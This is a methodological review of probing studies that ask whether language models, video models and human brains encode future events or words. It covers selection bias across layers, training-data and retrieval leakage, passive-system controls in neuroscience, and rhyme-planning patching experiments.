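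A related risk arises when a model grades its own answers, as Qwen3-1.7B did in Kazei's study. If the model tends to accept a particular kind of mistake, a probe on its hidden states may learn to predict the lenient grade. Kazei had a Google system with web search regrade all 784 answers. The Google system was stricter, but the probes still beat the word-based classifier at predicting its grades. When relabelling everything is too expensive, researchers can have a different judge grade a sample, seeing only each response and the marking criteria.

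### Choosing the best layer on the test set

A model with 30 layers gives a researcher 30 chances to get lucky. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, so there is nothing to find, and the test set has 100 examples. Each probe is then right 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the researcher tests a probe at every layer and reports the best, the expected result depends on how many of the layers behave independently:

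| Independent layers | Expected accuracy of the best | Chance that the best reaches 59% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4% |
| 5 | 56% | 20% |
| 10 | 58% | 36% |
| 30 | 60% | 74% |

An accuracy of 59% would be significant at the 5% level for a layer chosen in advance. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so testing 30 layers is like testing a smaller number of independent ones. But researchers often vary the probe and the position as well. Sarfati and colleagues tried 36 layers, three probe designs and seven positions on one model, a total of 756 combinations. A larger test set reduces the problem. With 1,000 examples, the best of 30 independent layers would average about 53% accuracy by chance.

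For that model, Sarfati and colleagues picked the probe from a grid of scores on the same test questions they used for the main result. Its AUROC was 0.756, which is far too high for selection to explain but almost the same as the 0.758 for the model's stated confidence. Selection favours the probe in that comparison, because the probe was picked from many candidates and there was only one version of the stated confidence. The probe's better calibration is more convincing, since it also held on two other sets of news questions. For their GLM and maths probes, they chose the layer using separate validation data.

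Kazei measures the probe's lead by comparing the best of 29 layers with the best of four text baselines, and warns that this selection alone could produce a lead of a couple of points. The 2.2-point lead for refusals in Llama 3.2 3B is in that range, but the 16.3-point lead for Gemma 2 2B is much larger.

Nested cross-validation removes the advantage:

1. Divide the groups of examples into, say, five parts, and set one aside.
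2. Within the other four parts, run an ordinary cross-validation for every layer and probe setting, and choose the combination with the best average.
3. Refit that combination on all four parts and score it once on the part set aside.
4. Repeat until each part has been set aside once, and average the five scores.

In the coin-toss example, step 2 will still find a layer that looks better than chance. But the labels in the part set aside did not influence that choice, so the expected score in step 3 is 50%, however many layers the researcher tried. Step 2 may choose different layers in different rounds, so the result measures how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer, rather than how well any one layer does. The inner splits also need to keep groups together, or step 2 will favour probes that memorise.

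Mendi and Bent nested their choice of layer in this way. Jalal-Kamali nested the choice of the penalty on large weights, which matters a lot with 100 prompts and 8,192 numbers per hidden state. Jalal-Kamali also shuffled the labels 200 times at each layer and reran the whole procedure each time, including the choice of penalty. From layer 16 onwards, accuracy with the real labels was higher than in any of the 200 shuffled runs, so p = 1/201 ≈ 0.005.

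These tests treat each layer separately, so they don't correct for picking the highest score, 0.866, from about 20 layers. To correct for that, a researcher would apply each of the 200 shuffles to every layer, record the best score from each shuffle, and compare the best score on the real labels with the 200 recorded scores. The correction would probably change little here, because every tested layer from 36 to 76 scored between 0.83 and 0.87. If the examples come in groups, the researcher should again shuffle labels between whole groups.

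### Events the model may remember

For probes of real-world events, the answer can also leak in through the model's training data. If those data describe what happened, the model's hidden states may contain the outcome, and the probe will decode a memory instead of a forecast, even if every split is clean and every label is correct.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama-3.3-70B only Kodak's name, its ticker and the date 29 July 2020, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, with "unknown" as a third option. The model gave "up" a probability of 0.9999. The price had risen by as much as 318% that day, after news of a large government loan. A probe that predicted Kodak's returns from hidden states on the original headline might only be recovering this memorised outcome.

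Gao and colleagues use the total probability that a model assigns to "up" and "down" as a measure of memorization. When this measure was one standard deviation higher, the model's response to a headline predicted the next day's return about a third more strongly. The effect disappeared for 2024, after the model's stated training cutoff of December 2023. A probing study could use this measure to check whether the probe does better on events the model appears to have memorized.

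But what a model claims to know is an unreliable guide to what it remembers. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B's factual accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but the model kept claiming knowledge until early 2023. GPT-5, by contrast, answered 76% of questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the answers. Of the facts it said it did not know, it got 75% right within the period it had knowledge of and 33% right after that period. Removing the events a model claims to know would therefore leave many that it remembers.

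Asking a model to ignore what it knows doesn't help much either. When GPT-5 was told to answer as of a past date, its claims of knowledge dropped from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed. There is no reason to expect such an instruction to erase the outcome from the hidden states.

A model can remember an outcome without using it in every task. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports tests of two GPT-6 models on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Given only a market's question, event and end date, the models claimed to know most outcomes and were right in about 98% of those cases. They claimed less knowledge of later markets, but their predictions of price changes over the next hour were no less accurate for those markets.

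### Testing on events after the cutoff

Testing on events after a model's stated training cutoff doesn't guarantee that the answers were absent from its training data. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, note that the stated date may cover only the main training data, while examples of user preferences collected later reveal something about subsequent events. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. That answer may have been a guess, since press reports in October had discussed a possible meeting.

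A model's release date is a safer limit on what it can know, provided its weights do not change afterwards and the prompt contains no later news. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used this limit for Qwen3, which has no official cutoff. The models most often gave their cutoff as October 2023 or June 2024. The weights were released in April 2025, so Chandak and colleagues trained on events up to that month and tested on events from May to August.

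Sarfati and colleagues' main model starts from Qwen3-8B, and they tested it on questions from this dataset. The probe's AUROC of 0.756 is therefore unlikely to come from memory of the events. Researchers have to repeat this check for every model, because a newer model's training data may cover the events in the questions.

A drop in a probe's accuracy after the cutoff doesn't by itself show leakage, because the later questions may be harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) found drops that looked like leakage, but none was significant once the researchers subtracted the change in accuracy of a comparison model with a similar record on other questions. Their design could still miss small leaks, or leaks that affected both periods equally.

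Mixing questions about the periods before and after the cutoff in one dataset creates another shortcut. In Kazei's data, Qwen3-1.7B answered 47% of questions about the earlier period correctly and 20% of those about the later one. A probe for correctness can exploit this gap by detecting which period a question is about. The hidden states separated the periods with 98% accuracy, but the text alone was enough for 94% to 95%, mostly because recent questions name a year. Kazei therefore added obscure questions about the earlier period, which the model usually gets wrong.

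### Retrieved articles and the questions themselves

Forecasting systems often add news articles to the prompt, and these can contain the outcome even when the model has no memory of it. Limiting the search by date doesn't reliably prevent this, because websites update old pages and search engines sometimes misdate pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, in pages from before October 2024. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October. The ranking of search results can also reveal later events. A search for "jan 6" in pages from before 2020 returned articles about American politics, probably because of the attack on the US Capitol in 2021.

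*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines four defences: a date filter in the search engine, a language model that screens the results for later information, tools that return only data from before the cutoff, and a block on the websites used to settle the questions. These can catch later facts, but not a search ranking that reflects interest that arose after the cutoff. Chandak and colleagues avoid search engines and retrieve articles from monthly news archives, using only those published at least a month before the question is settled.

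Articles published before the event can legitimately name the eventual answer, for instance in a list of candidates. Sarfati and colleagues' main model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the retrieved articles mentioned the answer and 26% to 33% when they did not. A probe for correctness may therefore largely detect whether the articles point to a clear favourite. Reporting the probe's score separately for questions with and without the answer in the articles would show how much the score depends on this.

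Finally, the choice of questions can reveal the answers. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A researcher who built a test set in 2025 from questions with known answers could include this one only because the answer was no. A yes was impossible before 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had a similar flaw. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the evaluation. A probe is especially prone to this problem because it can learn such patterns from its training labels even if the model treats the question as open.

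Questions written from news reports have a related bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the answer is almost certainly yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on the questions and answer options alone, with no articles. It answered up to 80% of the four-option questions in that dataset correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions from two forecasting websites, it scored 55% and 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

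## Can a system that predicts nothing pass the same test?

One way to check a test for forecasting is to run it on something that cannot forecast. A passive control system, such as a sound recording of a story, encodes the stimulus but cannot predict what comes next. If the recording passes the test, passing is not evidence of foresight in a brain or a network. The video models with their predictors switched off served a similar purpose, but the most thorough use of such a control comes from neuroscience, in a dispute over whether listeners' brains represent words they have not heard yet.

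### Brain activity that fits the next word

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, recorded brain activity through electrodes implanted in nine epilepsy patients as the patients listened to a 30-minute podcast. They represented each word as a vector, mostly using GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector and gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. They fitted a linear regression to predict brain activity from the word's vector, separately for each electrode and each moment from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after. This is the reverse of a probe, which would predict a property of the word from the activity. They then correlated the regression's predictions with the real activity for held-out words.

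At the 160 electrodes that responded reliably to words, the fit peaked 150 to 200 milliseconds after the word began, but it was already above chance 800 milliseconds before it began. With vectors from GPT-2, the fit was above chance up to four seconds before, though later papers usually give the figure as two seconds. The GPT-2 result is less surprising than it sounds, because Goldstein and colleagues used the hidden state from which GPT-2 predicts the word, and the model computes that state from the preceding words alone. A vector that summarises the last few seconds of speech ought to fit brain activity from those seconds.

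The fit before a word was also better when GPT-2 had ranked that word among its five most likely continuations. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that the brain constantly predicts the next word.

They had tried to rule out several other explanations. Filtering the recordings could leak activity from after the word's onset into the period before it, but by at most 93 milliseconds. Giving every distinct word a random vector, so that related words no longer had similar vectors, did not remove the effect, and nor did leaving out word pairs that occurred more than once. (The methods section describes a random split of words for this analysis, with the problems already discussed, although *Open reviews* lists the study among those with contiguous splits.)

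Goldstein and colleagues also found that a regression on both the previous and the upcoming word fit the activity before onset better than a regression on the previous word alone. This is Hewitt and colleagues' additive comparison, with the previous word as the simpler source, but controlling for one word is probably not enough. The podcast has about 5,100 words, or one every 0.35 seconds, so 800 milliseconds before a word begins, the listener is typically hearing the third word before it. The upcoming word can carry information about that earlier word even when the previous word is known.

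### The same pattern in word vectors and in sound

In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) treat the early fit and its advantage for predictable words as two proposed hallmarks of prediction. They first looked for both in two datasets from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic field from outside the head. In one, three people each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. In the other, 27 people listened to about an hour of computer-generated speech.

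The early fit appeared in both datasets, even with random vectors. In all three Sherlock Holmes listeners, the fit was better for predictable words, by 17%, 25% and 46% during the periods when the difference was significant. This difference did not appear reliably in the larger group.

Schönmann and colleagues then repeated the analysis, replacing the brain activity at each moment with the vector of the word the listener was hearing. For "You know my methods", the regression had to predict the vectors of "my", "know" and "You" from the vector of "methods". Both hallmarks still appeared, even though a GloVe vector is the same in every sentence and so cannot contain a prediction about a particular one.

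Schönmann and colleagues' second control was the sound of the speech, which they summarized for each word as the average energy in eight frequency bands and the overall loudness. A word's vector predicted the sound of the words before it better than chance in both MEG datasets' stories and in Goldstein and colleagues' podcast. In the Sherlock Holmes stories and the podcast, the prediction was better when the word itself was predictable. Words before predictable ones in the podcast were more often content words (52% against 45%), which could have affected the comparison, so Schönmann and colleagues used subsamples with the same mix of word types.

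In the computer-generated speech, the sound showed no advantage for predictable words, and neither did the listeners' brains. Schönmann and colleagues see this match as further evidence that the brain results follow the structure of the speech. The match is suggestive, but both measurements were weaker in this dataset. It had less than a tenth as many words per listener, and its sound measurements included the silences between words.

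A system that encodes only the present can produce both hallmarks. Suppose each word's vector is a single number that has a correlation of r = 0.2 with the activity while the listener hears that word. If neighbouring words' vectors have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the next word's vector will have a correlation of ρr = 0.06 with the present activity. ρ tends to be higher for predictable words. If it is 0.5, the correlation with present activity rises to 0.10.

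One reviewer asked whether prediction is simply picking up on such dependencies. Schönmann and colleagues replied that a spectrogram, which also contains the dependencies, represents a stimulus but does not generate predictions about it.

### Why correcting the word vectors does not help

Goldstein and colleagues' controls were meant to deal with this problem, so Schönmann and colleagues applied them to the passive systems. Keeping only the first occurrence of each word pair cut the Sherlock Holmes data from 85,719 words to 43,670, but random vectors still predicted the sound of earlier words. This can happen because different pairs can share a pattern. In both "the dog" and "a dog", for example, a short, quiet word comes before "dog", and a regression can learn that.

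A stricter correction is residualisation, which uses linear regression to predict each word's vector from the previous word's vector, then subtracts the prediction. After this correction, later vectors no longer predicted earlier ones. But the residualised vectors still predicted the earlier sound, and the advantage for predictable words remained wherever it had been present before.

The correction fails because it removes the relation between two sets of vectors, not the relation between words. The corrected vector for "Holmes" still identifies the word, so the regression can relearn that the sound of "Sherlock" tends to come before it. An artificial example makes this clearer:

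| Present word's vector | Present word's loudness | Next word's vector |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the three cases are equally common, the two columns of vectors are uncorrelated. Residualisation therefore subtracts only a constant, and the next word's vector still predicts the present loudness perfectly.

The same problem affects ordinary probes, which read the word from the activity. Goldstein and colleagues also trained a neural network to identify upcoming words from brain activity, and it succeeded from about a second before the word. Schönmann and colleagues point out that if dependencies let a regression predict present activity from a future word, they also let a decoder do the reverse. A more flexible decoder may worsen the problem by exploiting subtler dependencies.

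### How high should the bar be?

Schönmann and colleagues propose that early encoding should count as evidence for prediction only if it exceeds what a passive control achieves, and their MEG results did not meet this standard. In the podcast, the correlations for the sound were higher than those Goldstein and colleagues had reported for the brain.

Comparing the raw scores can unfairly favor either the sound or the brain. Brain recordings are much noisier than sound measurements. If only 4% of the variation in a recording is related to the speech, no model's predictions can have a correlation above 0.2 with that recording, so a brain that does predict could easily score below the sound. Schönmann and colleagues acknowledge that MEG is limited by noise and suggest that implanted electrodes might do better. On the other hand, the brain encodes the meaning and grammar of words it has already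 heard, and nine numbers about their sound capture little of that, so a brain that predicts nothing could beat the acoustic control.

They also state the criterion in terms of information, saying that if the brain predicts, its activity should carry more information about the upcoming word than the stimulus does. Taken literally, this is impossible by the data-processing inequality if the stimulus includes the whole story so far and the listener doesn't already know the story. The criterion makes sense only for usable information, or for a limited description of the stimulus, and then the result depends on how good that description is.

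### Words that nobody said

The passive controls do not directly address one result from Goldstein and colleagues. When GPT-2 predicted the wrong word, brain activity before the word fit the vector of GPT-2's prediction, and activity after the word fit the word the listener heard. In their example, the story begins "deep in the…", GPT-2 predicts "ocean" and the next word is "rainforest". A dependency between "rainforest" and the words before it would not explain why the earlier brain activity fits "ocean".

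But GPT-2 computes its guess from the preceding words, so the guess is probably tied to them even more closely than the real word. Activity that only encodes "deep" might fit the guess "ocean" quite well. Schönmann and colleagues did not test this, but a researcher could do so by using GPT-2's wrong guesses to predict the sound of the words before them. If the guesses predict the earlier sound better than the real words do, this result is ambiguous too.

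Goldstein's group does not seem to have published a direct reply to the critique. The closest thing to a counter-argument is *The Road Not Taken*, a 2025 preprint on recordings from spontaneous conversations. Brain activity before a word fit the vectors of several words that language models ranked as likely, not just the one the speaker used. The average vector of the top candidates fit better than a single candidate's, and adding more candidates to the average improved the fit further. The effect also persisted with random vectors.

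Averaging more candidate words may just describe the preceding words more fully, because the candidates again come from a model that has processed those words. The preprint's conclusion that the brain holds many candidates at once may still be right, but the passive control is worth running here as well.

### Is the code the same before and after the word?

Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, also doubt that the early fit shows prediction, but they partly disagree about why. They analysed the Sherlock Holmes recordings and the podcast recordings from Goldstein and colleagues. They removed the influence of the previous eight words, or about two seconds of speech, from each word's vector. The early fit barely changed, and leaving out repeated word pairs as well reduced it only slightly.

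They take this to mean that correlations between neighbouring words' vectors cannot explain the early fit. That may be true, but dependencies in the speech itself could still explain it. Schönmann and colleagues' residualised vectors still predicted the sound, and Azizpour and colleagues did not run their stricter correction on a passive system. Without that comparison, it is hard to interpret why the effect survived in the brain data.

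The main test by Azizpour and colleagues, temporal generalisation, is more informative. It involves training a model at one moment and testing it at another, to see whether the code for a word stays the same. If the brain activates a word early, in the same form it takes once the word is heard, a regression trained on activity after the word should also work on activity before it. They trained a separate regression at each of 151 moments and tested each one at all the others. The regression from 300 milliseconds after onset, when the fit was best, worked before the word only in a narrow window. That window accounts for at most about 400 milliseconds of the early fit, which went back about a second. When they removed from the earlier activity what it shared with the later activity, the overlap disappeared but most of the early fit remained.

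A reviewer of *Reassessing prediction in the brain* objected that a prediction need not have the same code as the word it predicts. It might, for instance, be a rough set of expected features that the brain transforms once the word arrives. If so, the failure to generalise rules out only early activation in the same code. Azizpour and colleagues accepted this in their response. Their results also make the test harder to interpret, because the code kept changing after the word began, so there was no stable code for an early prediction to match.

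They put more weight on a second test, in which they added the vectors of future words to that of the current word and checked whether the fit improved. Adding the next word helped only from about 250 milliseconds after the current word began. Words were 230 to 240 milliseconds apart, so by then the listener was already hearing the next word. Adding previous words helped from the start. An earlier study by Caucheteux and colleagues found that future words did improve the fit to fMRI scans, but it averaged word vectors over 1.5 seconds, which blurs the difference between neighbouring words.

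Azizpour and colleagues argue that this test covers abstract predictions too, because future words should have improved the fit if the brain represented them in any form that a linear model can read. In principle that is right, but the improvement could be very small. When two predictors are uncorrelated, their squared correlations add. If the current word has a correlation of 0.10 with the activity and the next word has one of 0.03, the two together reach

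√(0.10² + 0.03²) = 0.104

A gain of 0.004 is easy to miss, and another reviewer noted that significance tests were largely absent. The comparison with previous words is also uneven, because the previous word began about 235 milliseconds before the new one, so the response to the previous word is near its peak when the new word begins.

The result also conflicts with Goldstein and colleagues' finding that the upcoming word added something beyond the previous one. Azizpour and colleagues used a richer baseline, because a GPT-2 vector for the current word also summarises the words before it. But they got the same result with GloVe vectors, so the richer baseline cannot fully explain the conflict.

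The question is still open. In *Are predictable words processed earlier?*, Desbordes, Piron and colleagues (2026) analysed the Sherlock Holmes recordings using hidden states from LLaMA models that had not yet received the current word. The hidden states fit brain activity in two periods, around the start of the word and about half a second later. In the early period, deeper layers fit later activity, and this ordering was clearer for predictable words. Desbordes and colleagues suggest this might reflect early activation of the word's meaning. Since the hidden states summarise the preceding text, activity that encodes only that text might produce a similar pattern.

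### Running the control on a neural network

Researchers who probe artificial networks can use the same approach, and they have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can choose or build the passive system:

1. Choose a control that carries the same input but lacks the part that would forecast. For a language model, this could be the fixed vectors of the last several tokens, before any layer has processed them. For a video model, it could be the encoder alone.
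2. Train the same kind of probe on the control, with the same examples, targets and splits, and tune its settings separately.
3. Apply every correction to the control as well. If the control still scores above the base rate after a correction, the correction has not removed the dependencies.
4. Use Hewitt and colleagues' comparison to measure how much the hidden states add to the control.
5. Train another probe to identify an item while it is present, and test it on hidden states from before the item appeared. Do the same with the control.

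Step 4 avoids comparing raw scores from systems with different amounts of noise. But if the control covers only the last five tokens, a hidden state that retains information about the sixth most recent token may look like a forecast.

Both a pass and a failure at step 5 can be misleading. A probe for "Holmes" might respond to hidden states at "Sherlock" because both words occur in passages about the same detective, so the control should go through this step too. A failure is even less conclusive, because although a language model predicts its next token, its training doesn't require it to encode a token the same way before and after that token enters the input.

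If the hidden states add nothing to the control, the forecast is unproven, but there may still be one. Schönmann and colleagues say explicitly that they have not shown that the brain doesn't predict, and they cite many studies in which reading times and brain responses depend on how predictable a word is. People can predict words when asked. In Goldstein and colleagues' study, volunteers who guessed each next word of the podcast were right 28% of the time on average, while always guessing "the" would have been right 6% of the time. It is still unclear from the recordings whether people also predict words when they are simply listening.

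In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, a commentary on Schönmann and colleagues' study, Antonello (2026) argues that encoding methods are correlational and that the field also needs causal experiments. These are difficult in people because a researcher cannot replace the brain activity before one word with the activity before another. Researchers can make this kind of swap in a language model using activation patching.

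## Do language models encode words they have not yet written?

A later word is a convenient target for a probe because it doesn't need a grader, unlike the correctness of a whole answer. For words, the base-rate baseline is a unigram model, which uses only how often each token occurs. The simplest persistence baseline is a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it.

### Decoding a phrase from one hidden state

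In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) took the hidden state of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, at the last token of a passage. They tried to recover from it the second, third and fourth tokens that GPT-J would write next. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", so they looked for "York" and "City" in the hidden state at "in".

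They tried linear probes and also used GPT-J itself as the decoder. To decode with GPT-J, they ran it on an unrelated prompt, such as a request to say something about a topic, and replaced the hidden state at the end of that prompt with the one from "in". They then checked whether GPT-J continued with "New York City". The most successful version used ten trained vectors instead of the unrelated prompt.

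With the trained prompt, the decoder matched GPT-J's own choice more than 48% of the time for the second token ahead and about 47% for the fourth. A bigram model scored 20.1% for the second token. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers for these later tokens and at the last layer for the next token.

Accuracy hardly falls with distance, probably because Pal and colleagues supplied the tokens in between. To decode "City", they gave the second run "New York" as well as the transplanted hidden state, and "City" is easy to guess after "New York". The score for the fourth token is therefore weak evidence of how far ahead the hidden state encodes tokens. The bigram baseline covered only the second token. A better baseline would use the same trained prompt and the same supplied tokens, but a hidden state from an unrelated passage.

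The decoder is also very powerful. A hidden state that encodes only "Madison Square Garden" might be enough, since the remaining layers of GPT-J can supply the location. The linear probes had neither those layers nor the tokens in between. At layer 14 they predicted the second token correctly about 25% of the time, which is much less impressive than 48% but easier to interpret. The bigram model's accuracy was roughly five points lower.

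Even these scores come from fairly predictable text, because GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token at every test position. The trained prompt was right 95% of the time when GPT-J was more than 90% confident of its next token, but only 26% of the time when its confidence was below 30%.

### Preparing for later words, or just helping them

If a hidden state contains information about a later word, the network may have computed it to help predict that word, or it may have needed the same information to predict the next word. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call the first explanation pre-caching and the second breadcrumbs. A bread recipe can illustrate breadcrumbs: knowing the topic helps a model predict the next word, and a probe can use the same information to guess that "oven" will come up soon.

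Ordinary training allows both. The loss at one position depends on hidden states at earlier positions, so reducing that loss also changes what the network computes earlier. If ℓ_j is the loss at position j and θ_i stands for the weights as used at position i, the training signal is

Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i

Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models using only the terms with j = i. Later positions in a myopic model can still use earlier hidden states, but training never adjusts the earlier computation to make those states more useful to later positions. The myopic model's loss minus the ordinary model's loss, which they call the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

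They first built a task that is very hard without pre-caching. A network receives a series of random numbers x. At each position it has to output either the current number or, with probability p, the sum

sin(10x_{n−1}) + sin(10x_{n−2}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10})

A second input determines which of the two the network outputs. Computing ten sines at once is difficult for a two-layer network. It is much easier to compute each sine when its number arrives and add them up later.

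When p is 0.01, a given sine has a 90% chance of never being needed, but the ordinary network still learned to compute the sines. Its normalised error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero. Linear probes on ordinary networks also found sin(10x) in the first layer, at the position of x. The probes could not have computed it themselves, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear relationship.

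In natural text, pre-caching mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design on 4.6 million short passages:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one. So the myopic model keeps about 94% of the benefit of context, although its training never rewarded preparing information for later tokens. In another test, a second model was trained to predict only the next token from the earlier hidden states of a frozen ordinary model. Its loss was 3.26, so the ordinary model gives up very little accuracy on the next token to help later ones.

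The myopia gap grew with model size in the Pythia family, which was tested up to 2.8 billion parameters. But the models in these tests were retrained from existing ones instead of trained from scratch, so part of the gap may come from disrupting pre-caching that the models had already learned. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, so the tests could not measure preparation over longer distances.

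A probe cannot distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, because either can put real information about the future into a hidden state and let the probe beat a unigram or bigram baseline. If a probe decodes a later word from ordinary text, breadcrumbs seem the more likely explanation, at least in small models.

### How far ahead can probes see?

Besides the rhyme experiments described earlier, Ma and Rui ran tests on ordinary text. They trained linear probes on Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B to predict the token k places ahead, and counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily as k increased. At eight tokens ahead, it was no better than a unigram model's at any layer of the three models.

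Ma and Rui conclude that representations of distant words are not a general feature of these models' hidden states. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the probes had very little training data. A probe for Gemma-3-27B has about 1.4 billion weights (5,376 × 262,208), and Ma and Rui trained it on 1,000 passages, probably around 100,000 tokens. Many words would appear only once or twice, if at all. A probe with fewer outputs, such as one that predicts the type of word or the topic, might find information about the text eight tokens ahead.

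In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) also had trouble with direct probes. They trained a small language model on an artificial grammar with 32 symbols, then trained a two-layer probe to predict a later symbol from the hidden states at every layer and position of a prefix. The probe did clearly better than chance only for the next symbol. Another probe predicted later hidden states, with similar errors at every distance. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues considered these results inconclusive.

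They argue that a probe's error depends on how variable its target is. If a target is always zero, a probe predicts it perfectly, even though the hidden states contain no information about it. This is a good objection to raw errors, but a skill score avoids it, because the base-rate forecast also predicts a constant target perfectly and the probe can't improve on it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divided each error by the largest error in the series. Dividing by the base-rate error at the same distance would have made errors at different distances easier to compare.

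They instead measured mutual information. They trained one compressor to reduce all of a prefix's hidden states, about 135,000 numbers on average, to one of 256 codes, and another to reduce each later final-layer state to one of 64 codes. They then calculated the mutual information from how often each pair of codes occurred together.

On the grammar task, the information the prefix shared with later states dropped to about a fifth of its initial value within ten symbols. It did not decline steadily when the model had to write a path through a small graph. On short paths, the prefix shared more information with the state behind the second intermediate step than with the state behind the first. The paper concludes that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task.

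This method avoids training a probe on the answer, but mutual information is symmetric, and a later hidden state can draw on the prefix through attention. The two may share information because the later state contains a record of the prefix, even if the model prepared nothing for later while processing the prefix. The method also lacks a persistence baseline, such as codes made from the prefix's tokens alone, which would show how much of the shared information comes from the text itself.

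### Rhyme as persistence

Rhyming couplets look like a better test, because the last word of the second line is several tokens away but should rhyme with the first line. Ma and Rui had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, then removed the second lines and had each model write its own. The rhyming word came on average eight tokens after the line break. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict this word from hidden states at the last word of the first line, at the line break, and at the first few tokens of the second line.

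Probes at the line break did far better than probes eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, and better than probes at the start of the second line. In Gemma-3, the largest gap between the line break and the first token of the second line grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the gap was clear in the largest models but not in those with up to 8 billion parameters.

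The comparison with ordinary text is unfair because the first line of a couplet narrows the rhyming word to a few candidates, while the eighth token of an ordinary passage could be almost anything. A unigram model does not use the first line, so it is much too weak a baseline for couplets.

Suppose that, after first lines ending in "fright", a model ends the second line on "night" in 50% of cases, "light" in 30% and "sight" in 20%. Now suppose that the hidden state at the line break records only that the last word was "fright". From its training couplets, a probe can learn which words tend to follow "fright" and how often:

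| What the line break records | Exact word | Among the top five | Rhymes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "fright" | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| The word the model will use | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The probe that has access only to "fright" is making a persistence forecast. The second line will end with the same sound as the first, so a record of the past is enough to predict that sound. Ma and Rui's main results are for top-five and rhyme accuracy, neither of which can separate these cases. They report that exact-word accuracy follows a similar pattern at a lower level, but it can't separate them either without a baseline for how accurate a probe could be from the rhyme word alone.

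A probe given only the last word of the first line would provide that baseline. In the earliest layers, the hidden state at that word contains little besides the word itself, so Ma and Rui's probes there come close to this baseline probe. Their probes at that word perform best in those same layers.

### Moving the rhyme

To test whether the models use what the line break contains, Ma and Rui patched in hidden states from a run with a different rhyme, at either the last word of the first line or the line break. With "fright" in the prompt and a patch from a line ending in "fear", for example, one second line became "and hoped that someone would appear". When they patched all layers at once, the second line switched to the other rhyme this often:

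| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B used the line break to any real extent. In that model, patching a single layer at the last word worked well in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. At the line break, the effect rose at about the same depth and peaked at 63% in layer 33. The 95% interval for that peak is wide (48% to 78%) because there were only five pairs of prompts. But steering, which used 1,000 training prompts, gave the same pattern in the three largest models, with rates of 85% to 95% at Gemma's line break.

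Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma to five attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) in layers 28 and 30. At the line break, three of them direct at least 95% of their attention to the last word of the first line. Patching only what the five heads carry from that word to the line break switched the rhyme 57% of the time. Patching any one head had no effect, and neither did patching random sets of heads.

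Even in Gemma-3-27B, the line break's contribution may be persistence. The five heads copy something from the word that the second line has to rhyme with. The patching test counts any word with the right rhyme, so a line break that encodes "rhyme with *fear*" would pass as easily as one that encodes "end on *appear*".

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, ran a similar test on a much smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, using pairs of poems that were identical up to the line break except for the word just before it. Swapping the paired poems' hidden states at the line break in every layer produced the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the swap. The swapped states were measurably different, so the line break did record which word came before it, but the model made no noticeable use of this for the rhyme. The experiment could have detected an effect as small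 as 1.4%.

### Steering rhymes and answers

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *What's the Plan?*, where they call planning a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. They tested 23 models of up to 32 billion parameters by steering one hidden state near the end of the first line. For example, to move a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", they used the difference between the average hidden states for the two rhymes.

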